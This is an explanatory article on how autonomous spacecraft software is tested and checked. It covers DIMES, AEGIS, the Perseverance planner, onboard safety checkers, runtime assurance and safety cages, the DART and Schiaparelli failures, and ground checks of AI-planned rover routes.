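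The flight was a small statistical sample. Even if all 26 sessions had been independent tests and had met the predictions, they would support only the conclusion that the probability of failure was below about 11%, and some of the Earth sessions did not meet the predictions. But the flight was very useful for finding wrong assumptions, which NASA could then correct before people depended on the system.

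Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in 2026, and NASA planned to keep using OpNav for daily pictures and as a backup. NASA reports that Orion reached the edge of the atmosphere within 192 feet (59 metres) of its target and landed 0.59 miles (950 metres) from the predicted spot. These figures describe the accuracy of the whole flight, which would normally include tracking from Earth, so they don't show how accurately OpNav could have brought the crew home by itself.

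### When no answer is safer than a wrong one

The Descent Image Motion Estimation System (DIMES) measured sideways speed during the 2004 landings of Spirit and Opportunity, when there was no time for engineers to check its measurements. The rovers landed inside airbags, and a strong wind could have added more sideways speed than the airbags could withstand. DIMES had 20 seconds and 40% of the flight computer's capacity to measure that speed. The lander could then fire its rockets to reduce it.

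DIMES was allowed to give no answer in up to 10% of landings, but a wrong answer in fewer than 0.1%. Prokop and colleagues call this principle "do no harm". In a light wind, a lander with no estimate would survive, while a false estimate might make the rockets push it sideways. The 10% limit was also necessary, because without it a program could meet the 0.1% limit by never answering.

According to Tech Briefs, DIMES combined its pictures of the ground with readings from motion sensors and a radar altimeter. If DIMES matched the wrong features in two pictures, the speed it calculated would often conflict with the other readings, so it could reject that result.

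DIMES had four attempts per descent to produce a trustworthy estimate. If the attempts were independent, each could fail 56% of the time and DIMES would still meet the 10% limit, because $0.56^4$ is about 0.1. But four attempts over the same smooth plain would probably succeed or fail together, so the benefit of repeated attempts depends on how much the view changes between them.

Engineers tested DIMES by flying a camera in a helicopter over three places on Earth that resemble Mars. They also simulated descents with a program that turned pictures from orbit into views from a falling lander. The helicopter flights yielded more than 1,900 test cases. Even if these had all been independent and free of wrong answers, they would have supported an upper limit of about 0.16% on the rate of wrong answers, which is too high to demonstrate the 0.1% requirement. The case for DIMES therefore also had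 to rest on simulation and on its internal checks.

DIMES worked in both landings. Spirit would have hit the ground at the limit of what its airbags could withstand if the rockets had not reduced its speed. Opportunity was drifting so slowly that no correction was needed. (Two successes say very little about the failure rate, but the first one may have saved a rover.)

### Choosing which rocks to examine

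A wrong estimate from DIMES could have destroyed a rover, but most mistakes by AEGIS lose only a picture or a measurement. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses rocks for Mars rovers to examine. It outlines the rocks in a wide-angle picture, ranks them by criteria scientists have set, and points an instrument at the top-ranked one. On Opportunity the instrument was a narrow-angle camera. Curiosity can also fire a laser at the rock to find out what it is made of.

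Scientists may disagree about which rock is the most interesting, so there is no reliable test oracle for AEGIS's choice of target. Its safety rules are much easier to check. AEGIS must not point the camera at the Sun or fire the laser at the rover, and it must stop cleanly if interrupted. Its designers made it perform its own safety checks rather than rely on other rover software to catch a mistake.

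Prokop and colleagues report tests on pictures of many kinds of Martian terrain, in simulators of the rover's electronics, and on a rover in a large sandbox. One of the abnormal cases was a picture without any rocks. That would be a good test of software that chooses rocks, because it should choose none.

Operators let AEGIS carry out a few more of its steps on Mars at a time, so they could check that it found sensible rocks before letting it move an instrument. NASA chose to use it on Curiosity partly because it had worked on Opportunity, and Perseverance now has it too. The missions could take this gradual approach because they didn't depend on AEGIS. If it failed, scientists could still choose rocks themselves the next day.

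### Five layers on an Earth satellite

The Autonomous Sciencecraft, the software that detected the eruption of Mount Erebus from the Earth Observing 1 satellite, controlled much more than one instrument. Chien describes it as more than 100,000 lines of code, including a classifier that had learned from examples. NASA approved it for a six-month trial, and it did so well that it became the satellite's main operations software and remained in use until 2017.

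Software of that size almost certainly contained mistakes after testing. In surveys that Chien cites, finished software for NASA's space shuttle had 0.1 faults per thousand lines, while a broader survey found 1.4. At those rates, 100,000 lines would contain 10 to 140 faults, and OpNav's 8,800 lines would contain one to twelve.

The Sciencecraft team tested normal, faulty and extreme scenarios on equipment ranging from ordinary computers to close copies of the flight hardware. In a safety review, they also examined more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite. Reviewers work backward from possible damage to its causes, so they can find a danger without listing every input that might lead to it. They can miss a form of damage that nobody considers.

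Five layers then stood between a bad decision and the satellite:

- Operators followed procedures on the ground.
- The planner took the safety rules into account when it chose activities.
- The executive, which carried out the plan, checked the activities again.
- The satellite's basic flight software could reject a dangerous command.
- The hardware had protections of its own.

If each layer independently missed one unsafe command in ten, all five would together miss only one in 100,000. But the layers were not completely independent, because the team automatically generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. This was a good way to catch plans that violated those descriptions, but if a description gave the wrong power limit, the planner and the check would both use it.

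Chien considers the layers very effective, and the satellite's long service supports that judgement. Most of the problems that occurred in operation were what Chien calls systems engineering issues that appeared in the software, rather than basic programming errors such as misuse of memory. Code scanners are good at finding basic errors, but they do not check whether two correctly written parts of a spacecraft are suited to each other.

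IPEX, a small satellite that used the same planner, was easier to test. It did not actively control which way it faced, so its plans had to follow fewer rules. Its flight computer also ran Linux, like the developers' computers, so a test in the office was much closer to a test on the satellite.

### Replaying a year on Mars

The onboard planner for Perseverance manages most of the rover's day. It schedules the rover's activities and its sleep, which saves energy. If a drive finishes early, the planner can use the extra time. The program has about 56,000 lines of code and shares the rover's limited computer with other software.

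JPL tested parts of the planner separately and then the whole system, and engineers reviewed its design and code. Chien says the scenario tests included about a year of data from the rover's operations since landing. This data has a great advantage over invented cases because it includes combinations of tasks, delays and power demands that occurred on the mission.

The year of test data covered only a little more than half of the Martian seasons, because a Martian year lasts 687 Earth days. Temperature affects how much energy a rover needs for heating, so a plan that suits summer might leave too little power in winter. The testers could alter the temperature in a simulation, but they would have to estimate how everything else would change.

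The records also describe days that people planned. Suppose the rover finished a drive at noon and then waited until two o'clock to take pictures. The planning software might schedule the pictures for noon, when the cameras were at a different temperature and the battery held a different charge. The real data would show how long the drive took, but a simulator would have to supply the rest of the day. The more the software departs from the original timetable, the more the test depends on simulated data.

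A planning mistake can endanger even a rover that can stop and wait, because too little sleep could drain the battery it needs for heating and radio contact. Operators can use a version of the planner on Earth to understand possible plans and their results, and may notice an unwise plan before the rover follows it. As of spring 2022, JPL was deploying the onboard planner and aimed to have it operating in 2023.

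### Can a spacecraft finish its tests during the mission?

*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at the California Institute of Technology, proposes that future spacecraft adapt far more than these did. NASA has learned about Mars through 22 missions, each building on earlier ones. Repeating that approach at Saturn's moons could take centuries, because each journey there takes about ten years. The roadmap instead proposes sending one spacecraft that first surveys an unknown world, then changes its software and behaviour to suit what it finds.

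Ono and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could test such a spacecraft exhaustively. They point out that automatic fault responses and rover navigation already have too many combinations to try. Missions instead test representative cases, which resemble what the spacecraft will probably meet, and bounding cases, which lie at the extremes. Orion's pictures along its planned route were representative cases, and the very thin crescent was a bounding case.

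Testing bounding cases is convincing if difficulty increases steadily towards the extremes. For example, a motor that can drive a rover up the steepest permitted slope can presumably manage a gentler one. But a planner that works at two extremes may still fail in a transition zone between them. And for an unexplored world, engineers may not know what the extremes are.

The roadmap suggests giving more weight to validation and asking whether a system can adapt, as examiners do with pilots. An examiner watches the pilot handle a selection of situations, not every possible emergency. The comparison is limited because examiners have long experience of how pilots who pass go on to fly, and there is no similar record for adaptive spacecraft.

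A more practical proposal, "test-while-you-fly", is to validate some abilities during the mission, shortly before the spacecraft needs them. AEGIS and Orion's navigation have already shown that this can work. In both cases, people could check the results while another method was still available. Starting a rover on short, flat drives works the same way.

When the OSIRIS-REx probe arrived at the asteroid Bennu, its team found a much rockier surface than they had expected. They decided that the planned laser navigation was too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental method that used cameras. They had time to prepare the new method because the probe could stay near the asteroid.

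A flyby leaves no time for such a delay. A probe passing Neptune's moon Triton at 15 km a second would travel the width of the moon in three minutes, while a radio message to Earth takes about four hours. By the time anyone learned of a mistake, the probe would be more than 200,000 km past Triton, with no practical way to turn back. Ono and colleagues therefore accept that a spacecraft must behave correctly the first time during a short, irreversible phase.

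A landing has the same difficulty once the lander can no longer abort its descent. The team can test parts of the system during the journey, for example by calibrating the camera on stars. But they can't test the software on the lander's own images of the ground until it is close enough to take them, and by then the software has to act on the result.

For these phases, the roadmap recommends running many more simulations, using adaptive stress testing to search for dangerous cases and AI to help people examine the results. That could expose many faults before launch, but engineers would still have to guess what an unvisited world looks like. Even for Earth, the allowance that OpNav's designers made for the atmosphere was off by 10 km.

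## Can checking each decision on board replace testing every input?

A camera picture has far too many possible values to test, but the decision software makes from it may consist of only a few numbers. *Learning in Orbit* (Rowen and Chung, 2026) reports a case from a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cubes. A neural network picked out the Moon in a stream of thermal pictures. The result was a direction to point in, and the satellite turned to follow the Moon.

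An onboard checker is a program that examines each decision during flight and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It is simpler than the software that makes the decisions, so engineers can test it thoroughly, or even prove it correct, when they can do neither for that software.

### Keeping a camera away from the Sun

Suppose a neural network chooses where a satellite points its camera, and the camera must stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Engineers can describe any direction by three numbers, the coordinates of an arrow of length 1. If $p$ is the proposed direction and $s$ is the direction of the Sun, the angle $\theta$ between them follows from a short sum:

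$$\cos\theta = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + p_3 s_3$$

The cosine grows as the angle shrinks, and the cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.707. The checker therefore rejects any direction for which the sum is greater than 0.707. With the Sun at (1, 0, 0), it would give these results:

| Proposed direction | Sum | Angle from the Sun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 37° | reject |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 53° | accept |
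| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 90° | accept |

This calculation doesn't use the picture, so the checker rejects the first direction whether the network's error came from a shadow, a damaged pixel or an attacker's change to the picture. Testers can try directions just inside and just outside the limit, as they would for Spirit's tilt rule.

*Star-Tracker-Constrained Attitude MPC for CubeSats* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to protect a star tracker, a camera that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. The rule applies throughout a turn. This matters because if a satellite turns from 60 degrees on one side of the Sun to 60 degrees on the other, both ends are safe, but the shortest turn takes the camera straight across the Sun. A checker could test the direction at every degree of that 120-degree turn with only 121 short calculations. Every point on the way is within half a degree of a tested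 one, so keeping the tested points at least 45.5 degrees from the Sun guarantees at least 45 degrees throughout the turn.

The checker also has to allow for momentum. A satellite that is turning at 2 degrees per second, and can slow down by 0.1 degrees per second every second, needs 20 degrees to stop. If it is turning towards the Sun, the checker has to act when the camera is still 65 degrees away for it to stop at 45 degrees.

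Onboard checking can replace exhaustive testing only for dangers that people can state as rules. Engineers still need ordinary tests to find out whether the network does its job, because a network that always pointed the camera at empty sky would pass all of these checks. Lin and Logsdon therefore treat onboard checking as one layer of evidence, alongside testing, benchmarks and formal methods.

Rovers can divide the work in a similar way. In *MLNav* (2022), a network predicts where a rover is likely to be unsafe, so the planner can try promising paths first. A conventional program still checks a path before the rover may use it. On a processor like Perseverance's, each check takes about 12 milliseconds, so the rover can make only about 83 a second. A bad prediction wastes checks, but it doesn't make an unsafe path acceptable.

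### Checking a list of commands

Earth observation satellites mostly follow lists of hundreds or thousands of commands, which operators test on the ground and send up four to eight times a day. A planner on board could change the list without waiting for the next upload, for example to fit in an urgent picture or delete a cloudy one. But a planner that makes good use of the satellite's time is so complex that it is hard to prove safe. Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues propose leaving the planner unproved and checking each list it produces with a small "telecommand verifier" (*Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, 2020).

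The verifier contains a simple model of each piece of equipment. The modulator, which prepares data for radio transmission, can be off, on or in the middle of switching. The verifier then works through the list:

1. It starts from the satellite's current state.
2. It advances one clock cycle at a time, updating the equipment models as commands arrive and delays run out.
3. At each cycle it checks the safety rules. For example, the satellite must not start taking a picture while it is in the mode that points it at the Sun.
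4. If a rule fails, or a command arrives when the equipment can't accept it, the verifier rejects the whole list.

Suppose the modulator takes two cycles to switch on and has to be on throughout a transmission. A list that switches it on at cycle 10 and starts sending a picture at cycle 11 fails the check. The list would pass if it started sending the picture at cycle 12 instead.

The verifier follows only the one list the planner has produced, so it avoids the state-space explosion that limits model checking. It can follow just one list because each piece of equipment responds to a command after a known delay.

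Mussot and colleagues want the verifier to be sound, meaning that it accepts only safe lists, and as complete as possible, meaning that it accepts as many safe lists as it can.

Researchers tried the method on the specification of an observation satellite. Three pages of requirements became two pages of model code, and checking the model against the requirements took a day. A program translates the model into Lustre, a language for control software, and a certified compiler can turn the Lustre code into several thousand lines of C. People still have to review the Lustre code. The model covers equipment modes and timing but leaves out details such as the geometry of each picture, so the camera could still point at the wrong place even when a list passes the check.

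### What to do with an unsafe decision

After a checker finds an unsafe decision, something else has to control the spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the main options, which engineers call runtime assurance.

The simplest response to a decision that fails the check is to switch to a backup controller. The backup may only make the spacecraft safe, by turning its solar panels towards the Sun and contacting Earth, or it may be a simpler program that can carry on with the mission.

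A filter instead changes the command as little as possible. If $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command, the filter looks for the command $u$ that solves this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert u-u_{\text{net}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{while obeying every safety rule}$$

In the Sun example, the network proposed a direction 37 degrees from the Sun. The nearest permitted direction, (0.707, 0.707, 0), is about 8 degrees further from the Sun, so the camera still points close to the proposed direction. A filter can apply several rules at once, such as a Sun limit and a limit on turning speed. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works best when the filter can change low-level commands, such as those sent to the wheels that turn the satellite. A filter that can change only the target direction cannot directly limit torque or speed, and tends to intervene when it doesn't need to.

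A satellite can sometimes obey a safety rule without interrupting its observation. For example, it can roll around the line from its camera to the target without moving the target out of view. In the star-tracker study, the satellite rolls this way to turn its tracker away from the Sun.

A "watchdog" warns before any rule is broken. It estimates whether the network is likely to perform well, and can flag conditions that differ from those in which engineers tested the network. The spacecraft can then switch to a backup while it still has room to manoeuvre.

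### The safety cage

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes standards for European space projects, calls this kind of arrangement a safety cage. Engineers first list the ways the learned software could fail and the harm each failure could cause. They then write rules that intervene while the spacecraft can still avoid a catastrophe. The rules have to be strict enough to stop harmful outputs but permissive enough for the software to be useful.

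In one of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft approaching another uses a neural network to estimate the distance from pictures. A Kalman filter, a conventional program that combines measurements with a model of the motion, calculates a range of plausible distances. If the range is 48 to 52 metres and the network estimates 70, the spacecraft can ignore the network or back away. The handbook recommends conventional software for such checks and advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Two machine-learning (ML) programs might both fail on the same unusual picture.

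*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety cage that has flown. In October 2025, a neural network controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German satellite, using three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by spinning the other way. The team calls this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The cage limited the wheels' speed, and a separate monitor would shut the network down if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis.

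The published specifications show why the team wanted both protections. One wheel could store enough momentum to spin the satellite about its long axis at roughly 170 degrees a second. Limiting that wheel to 700 revolutions a minute reduces the spin to about 24 degrees a second if everything starts at rest, which is still above the monitor's limit.

After a shutdown, InnoCube would drift until operators reset it. This was safe because the solar panels on every long side could collect enough power even while the satellite tumbled. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. Before later flights, they retrained the network with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees a second, to make it less likely to trigger the monitor.

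### A network that had to avoid the Sun

Hobbs and colleagues tested a network with a task much like that of the network in the camera example. It chose target orientations for a CubeSat, and the satellite's ordinary control system carried out the turns. The satellite was supposed to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These two requirements could conflict as the Sun's position changed.

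The team started with a simple model of the physics, which they also used for combinatorial and adaptive stress testing. They then moved to a more detailed simulation and gradually added real equipment:

| Stage | Number of tests | Real equipment |
|---|---|---|
| simple simulation | thousands | none |
| processor in the loop | 10 | flight processor |
| hardware in the loop | 8 | flight processor, attitude control board and reaction wheels |

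All of these were closed-loop tests. The processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. They also revealed an error in calculating the target orientations. The thousands of simple simulations had apparently missed both problems, perhaps because they left out the parts of the system where the problems arose.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor near the chosen direction until the Sun came too close, then turned it away and kept it outside the 45-degree limit. The satellite's orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the simulated one, with the largest differences after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulations represented the satellite well. However, the team ran the simulations used in the comparison after the flight, with the real starting conditions, so they were not predictions.

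The team also tried a watchdog called BetterNet, which uses the activity inside the network to estimate the chance that the satellite will meet both requirements, based on patterns from earlier simulations. When the team applied it to the flight data, this estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

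The warning was early enough to be useful, but this was an easy case. The satellite lost its target because the network was correctly avoiding the Sun, whose movement is predictable, so a simple calculation might have given the same warning. BetterNet's separate score for unfamiliar conditions stayed low because the flight resembled the simulations, so the flight did not test whether BetterNet can recognise such conditions. BetterNet is also a statistical model fitted to data, which is hard to reconcile with the ECSS advice. A mistaken forecast would matter less if a conventional rule still enforced the Sun limit.

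Hobbs and colleagues left the results for their safety guardrail to a later paper, so their published results don't show how well it would stop a dangerous command.

### Checking routes from an AI model

Before Perseverance made its two AI-planned drives in December 2025, people and computers on Earth checked the routes. Nobody needed to understand how the AI model had planned them, because the the routes themselves could be examined.

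Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL says the test on the rover's virtual replica checked that the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation also projected the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the route.

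The engineers made only minor changes. In one place, pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. A check that used only the same orbital data would probably have missed the need for this change.

### When the checker has the same wrong information

A checker on a spacecraft often relies on the same sensors as the software it checks. If the satellite's estimate of its orientation is wrong by 20 degrees, a direction that it calculates as 50 degrees from the Sun may be only 30 degrees away. A checker using the same estimate would accept that direction even if 30 degrees is too close. Engineers can add a safety margin, but only for errors of a size they expect.

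This kind of error defeated a safeguard in 2005. NASA's DART spacecraft (not the later asteroid mission of the same name) was meant to approach a satellite without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* says it performed as planned for the first eight hours, although people on the ground noticed problems with its navigation. It then hit the satellite. The Jerusalem Post's *Spacecraft crashed into rendezvous satellite* reports that DART's faulty data indicated it was backing away when it was getting closer.

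DART's collision avoidance system was working. Via Satellite (2006) reports that it triggered 1 minute and 23 seconds before the collision, but the spacecraft lacked accurate information about its distance from the target. Nobody on the ground could take over because DART could not receive commands.

A check gives better protection when it uses a sensor that fails for different reasons than the system being checked. The ECSS handbook suggests using temperature sensors to confirm which side of a spacecraft faces the Sun. These sensors give only a rough answer, but a fault in the camera or the navigation software wouldn't affect them.

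### When there is nothing safe to switch to

InnoCube could drift harmlessly after its network shut down, but a lander can't do that during descent. Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars in 2016 with conventional landing software. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that a sensor problem gave the lander a badly wrong estimate of its orientation. When the software combined this estimate with radar readings, it calculated that the lander was below the ground. The software then released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

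A simple rule could have detected the error, since a lander hanging from a parachute can't be underground. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the software had no such rule. It compared the radar altitude with another estimate, but used the radar result even though the two didn't match.

Deciding what to do next is harder than detecting the error, because the lander still needs an altitude to time its thrusters. It might estimate its altitude from the last believable altitude and speed, but that estimate would get worse every second. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators believed the lander could still have landed safely with other checks in place.

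Where no option is completely safe, engineers can favour the less harmful mistake. In the ECSS handbook's example, a network decides when a Moon lander should fire its engines. Firing too late causes a crash, while firing too early wastes fuel that the lander may be able to spare. The handbook suggests also calculating the height by a conventional method and giving that method more weight as the lander descends. DIMES could withhold an answer for a similar reason.

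Switching to a backup can itself be dangerous. According to the handbook, a spacecraft may pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe one. For example, a satellite turning its solar panels towards the Sun might sweep its camera across the Sun.

### The cost of false alarms

Needless interventions can ruin a mission without damaging the spacecraft. Mussot and colleagues note that a satellite may take hours or days to recover after its fail-safe system interrupts its work. A checker that runs once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 caused a false alarm, the satellite would average almost one false alarm a day. If each recovery took a day, it would spend about half its time out of action. To average no more than one false alarm a year, the checker could raise one only about once in 31 million checks.

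Checking each decision on board is difficult because sensor readings can be wrong. The measured speed of an InnoCube wheel once jumped by about 185 revolutions a minute, although the satellite's motion showed that the wheel had not changed speed. If the true speed had been 600, the same jump would have put the reading above the limit of 700.

A checker can wait for several high readings in a row before acting, as Spirit's tilt rule did. But InnoCube's control loop runs only once a second. If the satellite were spinning at 20 degrees a second, it would turn another 60 degrees while the checker waited for three more readings.

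### Verifying the checker

European standards grade software from A to D by the harm its failure could cause. Software is in category A if its failure could cause a catastrophe that nothing else would prevent. Adding a suitable software checker can move the original program down to B, but the checker then goes into category A. The ECSS handbook does not cover machine-learned software in category A.

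The strictest requirements therefore move to the checker. This is very worthwhile if the checker is a comparison with 0.707 or a two-page model, but less so if it has to recognise rocks in a picture.

Even a correct checker protects only against the dangers its rules cover. A checker that used only AutoNav's limits on the shape of the ground would not detect soft sand, such as the sand where Spirit got permanently stuck in 2009.

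Decisions that are acceptable individually can also cause harm together. Suppose a satellite needs 30% of its battery to survive the night, and a checker permits any manoeuvre that uses less than 10%. Ten manoeuvres that use 8% each would all pass, but they would leave a full battery at 20%. The checker needs to track the total battery use, or examine the whole plan before the satellite starts it.
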